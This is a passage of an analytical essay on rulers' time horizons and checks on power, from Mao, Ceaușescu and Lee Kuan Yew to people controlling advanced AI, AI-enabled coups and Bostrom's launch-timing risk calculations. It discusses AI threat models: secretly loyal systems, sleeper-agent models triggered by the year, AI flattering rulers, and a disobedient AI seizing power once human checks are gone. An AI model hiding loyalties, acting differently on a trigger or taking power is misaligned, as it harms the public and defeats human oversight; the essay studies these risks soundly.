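The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, did report it. In July 1959, when the party's leaders met at Lushan, he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised the exaggerated claims and what he called petty-bourgeois fanaticism. Mao had the letter printed for everyone at the meeting and attacked Peng in front of them. He said that if the army sided with Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. The other leaders sided with Mao, who replaced Peng with Lin Biao, a more compliant general. A purge of "right opportunists" followed, and officials across the country learned that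 people who delivered bad news were punished.

Mao had been lowering some targets before the meeting, but he raised them again afterward. Officials collected the 1959 harvest around November, four months after Peng's letter, and deaths peaked the following spring. If the leaders had listened to Peng, they would have had time to collect less grain. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, ran down 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported.

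Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward range from the demographer Ansley Coale's 16.5 million to Judith Banister's 30 million and Frank Dikötter's 45 million. Many deaths went unrecorded, so demographers estimate them from later censuses and assumptions about how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter, a historian, relied on party archives. Even the lowest figure is higher than the most widely quoted death toll for the Congo, and most of these people died within about three years.

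### Ceaușescu pays his creditors

Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania from 1965, borrowed heavily in the 1970s to build refineries, steelworks and chemical plants. Romania owed about two-thirds of the debt to commercial banks at variable interest rates (Georgescu, 2023, *The strange case of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu*). The oil price tripled after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and the US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate as high as 20%. Many of the new plants were late or ran at a loss. By the end of 1981 Romania was over a billion dollars behind on its payments.

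This was a common problem, and more than thirty countries defaulted or renegotiated their debts in those years. Romania too reached agreements with creditor governments, in July 1982 and May 1983, according to the Paris Club's official record, *Romania*. The first gave it six and a half years to pay, at an average interest rate of 3.5%. Commercial banks also agreed to postpone repayment of $4.8 billion.

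Ceaușescu could have used the extra time to repair the economy. Instead, at a party conference in December 1982, he announced that Romania would stop borrowing, halve the debt by the end of 1985 and pay off the rest within two or three years after that. He missed the first target but more or less met the second:

| Year | Foreign debt, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2.9 |
| 1981 | 10.6 |
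| 1983 | 9.1 |
| 1985 | 6.8 |
| 1987 | 6.3 |
| 1988 | 2.1 |
| 1989 | 0.2 |

To get the money, Romania had to sell far more abroad than it bought. Georgescu puts its trade surpluses for 1981–89 at about $19 billion, or roughly $90 a year for every Romanian. The government exported meat and cereals while it rationed bread, sugar and cooking oil at home. It punished people who stored food, and it issued a "scientific" diet to justify eating less. It also cut off gas, heating and electricity for hours at a time, even in winter, and switched off street lights.

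Ceaușescu's sacrifices damaged the future as well, although he made them for its sake and they look like the work of a patient man. He cut imports of spare parts, so the machines he had bought with loans wore out. The Wilson Center's *Romania's Draconian Economic Policies*, a declassified American assessment, put industrial growth at only about 1% a year between 1985 and 1988 and judged that, in Eastern Europe, only Albania had lower living standards. A patient owner who could borrow at 3.5% would have kept his machines running and repaid the debt more slowly.

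Ban's *Sovereign Debt, Austerity, and Regime Change* offers a better explanation, that Ceaușescu repaid the debt to keep control of policy. The International Monetary Fund had lent to Romania on condition that it slow industrialisation, cut subsidies and devalue its currency. The Fund could withhold the next instalment if he refused, and it did so in 1981. The Fund and the banks were among the few bodies that could say no to him. Paying them off, at a cost borne by the Romanian people, left his power less checked than before.

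Nobody in Romania could do what the creditors had done. According to Betea's *Les strategies de Ceausescu*, Ceaușescu would see a minister alone, talk informally with the people closest to him and then have the party's leaders approve his decision at a formal session. He also kept foreign loans secret, so few officials knew enough to argue with him.

In March 1989 six veteran communists published an open letter against Ceaușescu. *Cold shoulder for Romania's harsh regime* (The Press, 1989) reports that one of them, the former trade union leader Gheorghe Apostol, told Voice of America he was not afraid because he would not live much longer. A short time horizon can make a person harder to intimidate, but the six could only protest, and the police detained or isolated several of them.

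That spring Ceaușescu declared the debt paid. He gave the total as $21 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), while Ţiu's *The payment of external loan, the last Ceausescu’s grandiose project* puts payments over the previous ten years at $12 billion. The larger figure probably includes interest and older loans. Ceaușescu also proposed a law banning new foreign borrowing, which would have bound later governments to a policy that had ruined the country.

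Even after the debt was gone, the government kept exporting, and the American assessment predicted that consumers would keep bearing the burden, this time to fund new industry and foreign currency reserves. Protests began in the city of Timișoara in mid-December. The army changed sides on 22 December, and three days later a firing squad shot Ceaușescu and his wife. The Los Angeles Times' *Romania Lifts Ban on Foreign Contacts, Money* (1989) reports that by the end of the month the new leaders were undoing his rules, including a ban on holding foreign currency.

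Ceaușescu's fall had causes beyond the debt repayment. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that year after the Soviet Union stopped supporting them. Poland's communists lost power too, although their country's debt had roughly doubled during the 1980s. Poland's government rationed meat for most of the decade, so Georgescu is too generous in citing it, along with Hungary, as a country that adjusted without hurting living standards. Still, the Polish and Hungarian leaders negotiated their way out of office, while Ceaușescu ordered his forces to shoot protesters. Eight years of cold and hunger probably help explain why so few people defended him.

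### Singapore's long-term policies

Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and three of his policies make him the usual example of a far-sighted strongman. The first was public housing, which housed about 9% of the population in 1960 and about four-fifths by 1985. The state forced landowners to sell cheaply, cleared slums and villages, built flats and sold them on 99-year leases.

Savings paid for much of this. Workers and employers had to pay into the Central Provident Fund, which the British had set up in 1955. Lee's government raised the combined contribution from 10% of wages to 50% by 1984 and let people use their savings to buy flats. The third policy was to accumulate reserves. Singapore usually ran budget surpluses, and in 1981 it set up a company to invest the money abroad.

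Lee must have been fairly patient to do this, but the housing also brought political benefits quickly. The government built more than 50,000 flats in its first five years, and their tenants could vote, so even a politician who cared only about the next election might have built them.

Lee's position was insecure at first. In 1961 the left wing of his People's Action Party broke away, and his government survived a confidence vote with 27 of 51 seats. In 1963 the authorities detained more than a hundred left-wing politicians and trade unionists without trial, and from 1968 to 1981 his party held every seat in parliament. He should have planned least in the early 1960s according to the formula for selfish rulers, but he began the housing programme then.

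Lee faced substantial checks on his power, although some were weak. He governed with strong colleagues in his party, above all Goh Keng Swee, who designed much of the economic policy. Lee later praised Goh for challenging his decisions. But after leftists nearly took over the party in 1957, Lee had changed its rules so that only members chosen by its leaders could vote for the leadership.

Singapore's courts protected contracts and property well enough for foreign firms to trust them, and for most of Lee's rule the final court of appeal sat in London. The courts restrained Lee much less in politics. In December 1988 the highest local court ordered the release of four people the government was holding without trial. The police rearrested them at once, and within two months parliament had changed the law to stop judges from reviewing such cases closely.

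Trade limited Lee more. Singapore had no oil or farmland to live off, and it bought much of its water from Malaysia. Its imports and exports together came to more than twice its national income. Foreign companies could leave if he seized their property or ran the economy badly, and he would notice within a year or two. In the early 1980s his government raised wages and pension contributions too fast. The economy shrank in 1985, and in 1986 the government cut employers' pension contributions from 25% of wages to 10%.

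Voters could correct him too, even though they had little chance of replacing him. Lee worried that educated women were having too few babies, so in 1984 the government gave the children of university-educated mothers priority in school admissions. The party's share of the vote fell by almost 13 percentage points in that December's election. It still won 77 of the 79 elected seats, but it scrapped the scheme the following year.

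Lee was slower to correct a mistake that neither investors nor voters punished. A campaign that began in 1972 urged couples to stop at two children. Within about three years, the birth rate fell below the level needed to replace the population, but the government did not reverse the policy until 1987. By then small families had become the norm, and later governments have spent heavily trying to encourage larger ones.

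Lee differed most from Hitler in how he prepared for his own death. He spent years choosing younger ministers, and at 67 he handed over to one of them, Goh Chok Tong. He also feared that voters might one day elect a government that would spend the reserves. In 1991, shortly after he stepped down, parliament created an elected president who can veto spending from reserves that earlier governments built up. Lee wanted to bind his successors, as Ceaușescu did, but they could still spend those reserves if the president agreed. In 2009 the president agreed to release billions of dollars during the financial crisis.

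The veto has not always worked well. Ong Teng Cheong, the first president elected by voters, complained that officials took years to give him even a list of the assets he was supposed to protect.

### Why grand schemes fail

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott tried to explain why so many plans to improve people's lives ended badly. He thought the worst disasters needed four things together: a state that simplifies society so that officials can count and manage it, for example by putting everyone in standard villages; great confidence that science and planning can redesign life from above; a government willing to force its plan on people; and a society too weak to resist.

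The simplification does harm because officials leave out what they can't record. A farmer knows which of his fields floods and which neighbour will lend him an ox, and no plan made in the capital includes such things. Scott pointed out that even factories depend on this kind of knowledge, since workers can stop production by following the official rules exactly. People who can resist a plan ignore its worst parts or make the planners change it, but when they can't resist, it goes ahead as written.

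His account fits the Leap closely. Party officials ordered peasants to plant seedlings very close together and plough extremely deep, and experienced farmers who knew better could not refuse. It also fits rulers who meant well. In the 1970s Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's president, moved at least five million people into planned villages, partly to give them schools and clinics. Soldiers burned some of the old houses to stop people going back. Many of the new villages were too far from good fields, and food production fell.

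But democracies have run such schemes too. One of Scott's main examples is Brasília, which an elected president, Juscelino Kubitschek, built on an empty plateau. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and he feared that a successor would abandon the project, so he had the new capital ready to open in April 1960, less than four years after work began. Hamilton had expected a president in this position to avoid great projects, but Kubitschek responded to the term limit by hurrying, much as Hitler did to his own mortality.

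American cities demolished neighbourhoods for urban renewal between 1949 and the early 1970s, forcing out perhaps a million people. American states also sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1927. Elections and courts did not stop these programmes for decades.

Scott could answer that democracy matters because it lets people resist, and that many of these victims couldn't. Urban renewal fell heavily on poor black districts, and most of the people states sterilised were in institutions. In richer parts of New York, residents organised and stopped a motorway that would have cut through lower Manhattan. The people with a stake in the decision need a share of the power, as with the English Parliament and its bondholders.

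The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine, because newspapers report hunger early and governments fear the voters. India avoided any disaster like the Leap after independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused in total. Voters and journalists seem to be much better at stopping a sudden catastrophe than at reducing deaths that continue year after year.

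Singapore fits Scott's argument less well. Its government was confident, planned extensively, faced a weak civil society, and put villagers into standard blocks whether or not they wanted to move. The flats were still a success, perhaps partly because the government built them in stages and improved them as it went. The first were tiny emergency flats, and later ones were larger because families with more money wanted more room. Scott advised planners to take small steps and prefer ones they could reverse.

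### The four compared

| | Hitler | Mao | Ceaușescu | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | A racial empire in the east | Communism and industrial power | Heavy industry without foreign control | A rich and secure city-state under his party |
| Timetable | A plan for generations, with the war in his own lifetime | Cut from fifteen years to two or three | About six years to clear the debt | Decades, with successors in place |
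| Main danger to his rule | Assassination and defeat | Party colleagues | The army and a popular revolt | Losing his majority, in the early 1960s |
| Who could say no | Almost nobody after 1938 | Party leaders, if they acted together | Foreign creditors, until he repaid them | Investors, and to a lesser degree colleagues and voters |

All four men looked far ahead, so patience alone doesn't explain why Lee did so much better. The risk of being removed doesn't explain it either. Ceaușescu held power for 24 years and Mao for 27, and neither seems to have plundered because he expected to lose power.

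Their aims differed more. Ceaușescu could pay off Romania's debt while Romanians froze, and Mao could report millions of tonnes of steel while peasants starved. Lee wanted a trading city that foreign firms would trust, and he could hardly have built one without healthy, educated workers, so he was less free to ignore his people's welfare, whether or not he cared about it.

With only four famous cases, it is hard to separate the effects of rulers' aims from the effects of checks on their power, and Lee may also have been lucky. Singapore had fewer than two million people at independence and almost no countryside, so he could see for himself how most of his policies were working. He also had no realistic prospect of conquering anyone, and might have behaved differently with China's army.

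Mao's career offers a better comparison, because the same man faced different degrees of resistance within a few years. At Lushan in 1959 his colleagues gave way, and the famine got worse. In January 1962, after they had seen the results, Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told seven thousand officials that the disaster was mostly due to human error, and Mao had to criticise himself. Liu and his allies let peasants farm small plots again, and harvests recovered. But they left Mao at the head of the party and Lin Biao in charge of the army. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution against them, and Liu died in detention three years later.

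## Arguments about one person or a small group controlling advanced AI

Mao could turn on the party's other leaders in 1966 only because Lin Biao's army would obey him. Every ruler has needed other people to obey, and has lost power when enough of them stopped or when the ruler died. An obedient AI could end that dependence if it could do the work of soldiers, officials and farmers. Nobody has yet ruled through such an AI, so arguments about how its controller would behave have to rely on theory and on the behavior of rulers who still needed other people.

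### Four limits on past rulers

Overthrow, death, dependence on other people and bad information have limited every ruler so far. Of these, AI would probably most directly affect a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials, and with it the risk of overthrow. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a few people seize control of a country. A head of state could insist that the AI systems in his army and civil service obey him personally. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself before selling them to the government. Or a small group could have sole use of AI much more capable than anyone else's.

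Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the danger will rise abruptly once robots can completely replace soldiers. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, he says that a leader whose soldiers merely use AI still needs their cooperation, but one with a robot army doesn't need to persuade anyone. Secret loyalties could also spread, because a company's AI might pass its loyalty on to the next AI it designs, and later to the army's robots. Researchers have built crude versions called sleeper agents, such as a model that writes sound code unless its input shows that the year is 2026. Davidson considers these far too simple to stage a coup, but they show that a system can hide what it will do.

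Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, makes a similar argument about workers. If machines do all the valuable work, people have no labour to withhold, so a strike achieves nothing. Governments also have a reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because such citizens produce more and pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid nearly all the taxes. Olson's stationary bandit would then have no economic reason to leave his subjects anything. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Hadshar adds that needing many people's cooperation limits how crazy a project can be. Hitler's order to destroy Germany's bridges and factories partly failed because officials disobeyed it, and obedient machines would have carried it out.

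Even the most secure tyrants have held power only until they died. In an article on "stable totalitarianism", 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to war, internal resistance and failed successions. A regime with much better AI than its rivals might defeat foreign enemies and detect resistance early. Its leader might then use medicine to live much longer, or instruct an AI to keep pursuing his goals after his death. Such an AI would lock in his goals much more firmly than a human heir, who may have his own ideas, because engineers can copy and check a computer file so that it never changes.

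80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%, partly because it expects people to resist fiercely. The economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Both estimates are based mostly on judgement.

Bad information differs from other limits on a ruler's power because it has usually hurt his subjects more than it has protected them. Officials gave Mao false harvest figures because they were afraid. An AI need not misreport out of fear, so it could in principle solve the dictator's dilemma, in which people who fear a ruler hide the truth from him. It could give him accurate harvest figures, but it could also identify exactly who opposes him.

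All this would change the formula for a ruler's time horizon in a limited way. Suppose nobody can remove him, and medicine keeps his yearly risk of death at 0.07%, about that of a healthy 20-year-old. He can expect to rule for about 1,400 years. But if he is only as patient as the rulers in the earlier examples (b = 0.97), he still gives a benefit a century away only about 4% of the weight he gives the same benefit today. The formula also doesn't measure whether he cares about anyone else.

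### Cousin_it's case against an overlord

In 2026 Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated whether a person who controlled advanced AI would treat others well. Over a month they privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts, each strengthening his statement against the other's. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagreed about whether, if neither happens, it would be worse for a few people or many people to control obedient AI.

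Cousin_it argued that the less accountable rulers have been, the worse they have treated people. His example was Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. He added that the early United States drove Native Americans off their land even though it didn't need their labour, just as a ruler with AI wouldn't need to force anyone to collect rubber. Even a ruler rich enough to spare some land easily might prefer to give it to other people, or to new creatures that pleased him more.

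Even a ruler who wanted to help might force his religion or ideology on everyone. Cousin_it didn't expect a wise AI to stop such a ruler, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. He cited the American government's demand that the AI company Anthropic let it use the company's AI without restrictions. A ruler whose AI always agreed with him could come to see other people as less important or less real.

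He thought several overlords would be worse than one because they would have to compete with each other. Helping ordinary people would use up resources, so the overlords who cared least about people would tend to win. How quickly this would happen depends on how much generosity slows growth. Suppose two rivals start with equal economies that grow by 50% a year, but one gives away enough to reduce his growth to 49.5%. After a century, his rival's economy would be only about 40% larger. That might be enough to win a war, but the generous ruler could survive for a long time first.

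### Herd's case for secure power

Herd claims that most people wish others more good than harm, at least in good circumstances. He thinks rulers have behaved badly mainly because they were competing, afraid or badly informed. A king who expected his enemies to torture his family if he lost power had reason to be ruthless. Someone with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safer than any ruler in history. Herd expects safety to improve people, so he thinks secure power "purifies" rather than corrupts.

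Herd's next premise is that kindness would cost very little. A Russian noble who freed his serfs lost much of his income. But if AI made the economy ten thousand times larger and its owner gave away 1%, everyone else would share a hundred times today's income. The owner would only have to ask his AI to arrange it. Herd thinks most people care at least slightly about strangers, and slight concern would be enough when giving costs so little.

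Herd also blames ignorance for many of the deaths under dictatorships. Besides Mao's famine, he mentions a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The region slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that it crippled production for years, and the party chief killed himself. Herd expects a superintelligence to prevent mistakes like this.

Herd's last premise is that a ruler's opinions on the day he takes power matter less than what he will think after decades or centuries of reflection with an honest adviser and plenty of critics. Herd doubts that a ruler would fix his plans in advance, since that would mean giving up his freedom to change his mind. Herd can imagine people having to celebrate the ruler's birthday for a thousand years, but he can't imagine that the ruler would never want anything more interesting.

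Herd puts the chance of good to very good results at 90–99% and the chance of very bad ones at 1–10%. The very bad results come mostly from winners who are sadistic or have no empathy, because more security and knowledge would only help them do harm. Together, the two ranges imply almost no chance of a merely poor future, such as one in which people are comfortable but can't leave the ruler's church. Herd says he is very uncertain and has found almost no careful work on the question, so his figures are best read as his opinion.

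The evidence for his central claim is thin. Laboratory experiments on power lasted about an hour and had mixed results. He rightly points out that past rulers were never secure in his sense, but this also means they provide no evidence that security improves people. Ignorance and fear also explain only some of what rulers have done. Leopold, for example, had a safe throne in Belgium and spent Congo money on monuments there.

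### Objections to Herd's argument

Herd's argument relies heavily on reflection, but one reader replied that comfort tends to discourage it. People often examine their lives because something is going wrong, and when they are rich and safe, many look for entertainment instead. The reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish and who never faces a difficulty unless he asks for one. The child probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and an adult with unlimited power might not either.

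Herd answered that the ruler would only have to tell his AI to make people's lives better, not become a philosopher. This answer is reasonable if the ruler wants people to be happy as they are, but weaker if he thinks he knows what they should become. Mao, for example, was confident about remaking peasant life, and his confidence did not come from ill will towards peasants.

The AI might also shape the ruler's views. An adviser that keeps pointing out contradictions in his opinions may lead him towards Herd's own ideal, a largely libertarian society that tries to make everyone's life go well. An adviser that recommended Confucian or Christian books might lead him to a different ideal, and he could be just as satisfied with it. Whoever trained the AI would then have a great deal of influence over what he concluded. Herd expects the AI to be honest unless the ruler asks for flattery, and thinks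 the ruler would remember having asked. But Herd concedes that today's systems flatter their users a lot, and that a ruler might avoid anyone who raises painful questions.

Rulers would also still want admiration. Many people who are physically safe worry constantly about what others think of them, and a ruler with this worry could control schools and newspapers to protect his reputation. Herd accepts that this motive would remain, but thinks it is much weaker than the fear of torture. He thinks it may even help, since the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want. He also thinks praise loses much of its appeal when people are forced to give it, although many dictators seem to have enjoyed such praise.

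The people who win power may be unusually bad to begin with. Hadshar thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits. Herd partly agrees. He thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1% of people are dangerous in this way and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, the chance that the winner is one of them rises from 1% to about 9%, near the top of Herd's range. If they are twenty times as likely, it is about 17%.

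It is hard to know how strong this bias would be. Someone who took power through AI might need less skill at intimidating rivals than Mao did, and more understanding of the technology. Trustworthy people also gain power, because others support them. But a decent person may refuse to seize a country even if he could. Herd replies that such a person would act once his AI warned him that someone worse would otherwise take over. However, a flattering AI would give an ambitious person the same warning.

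### Few hands or many

Herd claims that one ruler would be less dangerous than millions of people who each had an AI able to invent weapons and build better AI, not that one ruler would be safe. Some of those people would want to destroy or conquer everyone else, and the first to act might win. To prevent this, a government would have to watch every laboratory and computer, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that distributing AI widely was supposed to avoid.

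Cousin_it replied that defences improve too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find a cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. He also argued that spreading power has usually helped the people it affected, and cited the end of India's great famines after independence. Herd answered that the world would need good defences against every kind of weapon, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

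Suppose a million people have such an AI, and in any year about one of them tries to kill everyone.

| Share of attempts that defences stop | Chance that an attempt succeeds within a century |
|---|---|
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 1% |

The last two rows happen to match the ends of Herd's range for a very bad single ruler. On these numbers, whether one ruler is safer depends on whether defences let through one attempt in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and nobody can estimate that rate for weapons that don't exist.

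There are also options besides one owner and a million. AI companies already let a very large number of people use powerful systems without letting them remove the restrictions. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because an average of several people's wishes is less likely to be monstrous, and that it would be better still if the public directed the group. His worry about weapons is a reason to restrict what people can do with AI, but not to let one person set the restrictions.

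Hadshar accepts that concentrated power could reduce some dangers, such as great-power war and AI companies neglecting safety because they are racing each other. But she thinks regulation and international agreements could reduce them too. The struggle to become sole ruler could also make all these dangers worse before anyone won.

### Before power is secure

Herd's prediction about character applies only to someone whose power is already secure, and nobody starts out with secure power. A person trying to take control of a country with AI would have rivals who might seize control instead, and a government that might arrest him. He would face a higher risk of removal than most dictators do. Herd expects the period before anyone's power is secure to be rough, and rougher if several people are competing.

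The danger that a rival will seize power first encourages haste. Suppose a man could use his AI to seize power now, with a 10% chance that it will turn on everyone, or spend a year testing it and reduce that chance to 5%. During that year, there is a 15% chance that a rival with an equally untested AI will move first. He has a 90% chance of ruling if he acts now, but only about 81% if he waits. So he acts now, although waiting would cut everyone else's risk of disaster from 10% to about 6%, even counting the risk from the rival's AI.

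Someone who seizes power with AI is also in danger from that AI, because he can't easily check that it is obedient. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the Forethought report, points out that even today's dictators rely on other people to keep their power. If he replaces those people with AI, they can no longer notice when something is wrong. A reader of the summary argued that a human coup would therefore make it much easier for a disobedient AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI with weapons while he had few humans to keep it in check.

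Secret loyalties create a similar problem. A president with a robot army may wonder whether the company that built it can switch it off or turn it against him. He might respond by jailing the engineers or taking over the company. Unless he can be sure the robots are loyal to him, he will still face some risk of removal, and he may behave more like a dictator who fears his guards than like Herd's relaxed philosopher.

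A ruler who is afraid may also make decisions that he can't reverse later. He may order his AI never to accept a new ruler or new goals, so that a rival who captured it couldn't redirect it. Herd thinks a secure ruler would avoid binding himself. An insecure ruler has a strong reason to do it, and by the time he feels safe enough to reflect, he may no longer be able to change the order.

Hadshar notes that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own power. A ruler whose power was completely secure would therefore gain nothing by torturing dissidents, though he might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. He would also have no reason to keep a promise that had become inconvenient. Herd expects ordinary goodwill to restrain him, but Hadshar does not think goodwill alone is enough.

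### The gamble on a longer life

A selfish ruler with a long time horizon may be reckless even if he is well informed. Suppose he expects to live for another 20 years. If he launches a superintelligence and it works, it will cure ageing and he can expect to live for another 200. If it fails, it will kill everyone at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching gives him an average of 200(1−x) more years. This is more than 20 as long as x is below 90%, so launching can increase his life expectancy even when it will probably kill everyone on Earth.

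Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this kind of calculation for everyone now alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. His general rule is that the risk must be below

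1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the selfish ruler's limit rises from 90% to 95%.

These figures treat the two-hundredth year of life as worth as much as the next one. Few people feel that way, and a ruler who discounts the future should be more cautious:

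| Weight kept after each year of delay (b) | Present worth of 20 years | Present worth of 200 years | Highest risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfectly patient) | 20 | 200 | 90% |
| 0.97 | 15.2 | 33.3 | 54% |
| 0.90 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 12% |

Patience makes this ruler more dangerous, because the extra years he wants are all far in the future. Bostrom also finds that discounting usually favours a later launch. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person then wants the improvement soon. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Using a typical value for this, which Bostrom takes from health economics, lowers the perfectly patient ruler's limit from 90% to about 82%, which is still very high.

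In practice a ruler can often wait while researchers make the AI safer, in which case his age matters a good deal. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% now and will be 10% in ten years, and success means 200 more years of life from the day of launch. A ruler of 70 has a 5% chance of dying each year, so he expects about 20 more years without AI. A ruler of 30 has a 0.1% chance of dying each year over the next decade.

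| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Expected years for the ruler of 70 | 160 | 116 |
| Expected years for the ruler of 30 | 160 | 188 |

The old ruler launches now because he has a 40% chance of dying before the safer launch. Bostrom makes the general point that old and sick people should prefer an earlier date than young and healthy people. Hitler reasoned similarly about the timing of his war. But once the early launch has succeeded, the ruler has 200 years to lose and may become very careful.

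Someone who cares about later generations would reason differently. If he cares equally about everyone who will live in the next ten thousand years, he would lose about a thousandth of what he values to a ten-year delay and all of it to extinction, so he would wait ten years to reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. He might still be dangerous to people alive now, because he could accept great suffering among them in return for a slightly safer future.

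Bostrom deliberately leaves out later generations. He isn't writing about dictators, and he warns that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop AI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He compares developing superintelligence to a heart patient considering risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. Unlike the patient, who chooses for himself, a ruler who launches a superintelligence takes the risk for eight billion people, most of whom he has not asked.

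A reader of the online version of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they do, but noted that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom called the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should have wanted an earlier launch than most people, but he was more afraid that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

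### Gambling for wealth

AI could also make people much richer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed that benefit against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants the greatest total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

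Suppose the AI makes everyone 10% richer each year, with a 1% yearly risk of killing them all. Suppose also that a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6, and that each 10% rise in income adds about 0.1 to that, however rich people already are. The planner then keeps using the AI until a year of life is worth 10, because at that point the gain from another year of growth (0.1) equals the expected loss from a 1% risk of killing everyone (1% of 10). This takes 40 years. If people survive, they are then about 45 times richer, but the chance that everyone dies along the way is 33%.

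If extra wealth loses its appeal faster, so that a year of life is never worth more than 7 however rich people become, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a model where the risk of extinction rises with consumption. The planner accepts very little risk when extra wealth loses its appeal quickly, however fast AI makes the economy grow. He accepts much more when it loses its appeal slowly, and more still if growth is faster.

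A selfish ruler who is already very rich should therefore have little reason to risk his life for more money. He has much more reason to risk it for a longer life, which money can't yet buy. Jones also found that the planner accepts far more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths. The most dangerous ruler may be one whose desire for more never fades, such as a conqueror who wants the next country as much as he wanted the last, because he would always find another gamble worth taking.

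*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a ruler will launch an AI only if the risk is 90% or lower. If the risk is 95%, he leaves the AI switched off. If researchers then reduce it to 80%, he launches the AI, and the danger to everyone else rises from zero to 80%.

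Pessimism can also make such a ruler worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging a risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it, because people who may not survive care less about later years. In the formula, a yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as a risk of removal. If b is 0.97, lowering the yearly risk from 2% to 1% raises the value of receiving a benefit of 1 every year forever from about 20 to 25, while lowering it from 11% to 10% raises that value only from about 7.3 to 7.9. A selfish ruler convinced that disaster is coming would therefore give up much less to make it slightly less likely.

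## Who can overrule the people who control AI in 2026

The people who control the most capable AI systems in 2026 run companies, and several have made it impossible for shareholders to dismiss them. Two older cases give some idea of what to expect: company managers who became harder to replace, and the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone.

### Managers whom nobody could buy out

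In the 1980s a raider could buy up the shares of a badly run American company and replace its managers. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed laws that made this much harder. Unless the board had agreed beforehand, a raider had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, and many raiders needed those sales to pay for the takeover.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they have less to fear. A state's law protects every firm incorporated there, wherever its factories are. One factory in New York might belong to a firm protected by Delaware's 1988 law, and another to a firm incorporated in California, which had no such law. Both factories would face the same local economy, so a difference that appeared between them after 1988 would probably come from the law.

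At protected firms, the yearly closure rate for old plants fell by about 2 percentage points, from about 9%, and the opening rate for new ones fell by up to 2 points, from about 7%. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff, while productivity and profits fell. Head offices took on about a tenth more people, but the firms as a whole did not grow. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that these managers preferred a quiet life to expanding their firms.

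The managers avoided hard decisions, perhaps because they were short-sighted or because closing a factory is unpleasant. They didn't loot their firms or gamble them on a grand plan, which are the two fears about unchecked rulers.

AI companies may turn out differently because most of their leaders are founders with large ambitions, whereas 90% of the chief executives in one sample of big American firms owned less than 5% of their company. It is also unclear how much the laws protected managers, since many firms already had other defences against hostile takeovers.

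Competition seems to matter too. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, by Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller, found that the same laws hurt performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones, presumably because a manager who took it easy there would lose customers. AI developers have strong rivals, so managers taking it easy is probably not the main danger.

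### One person's power to launch

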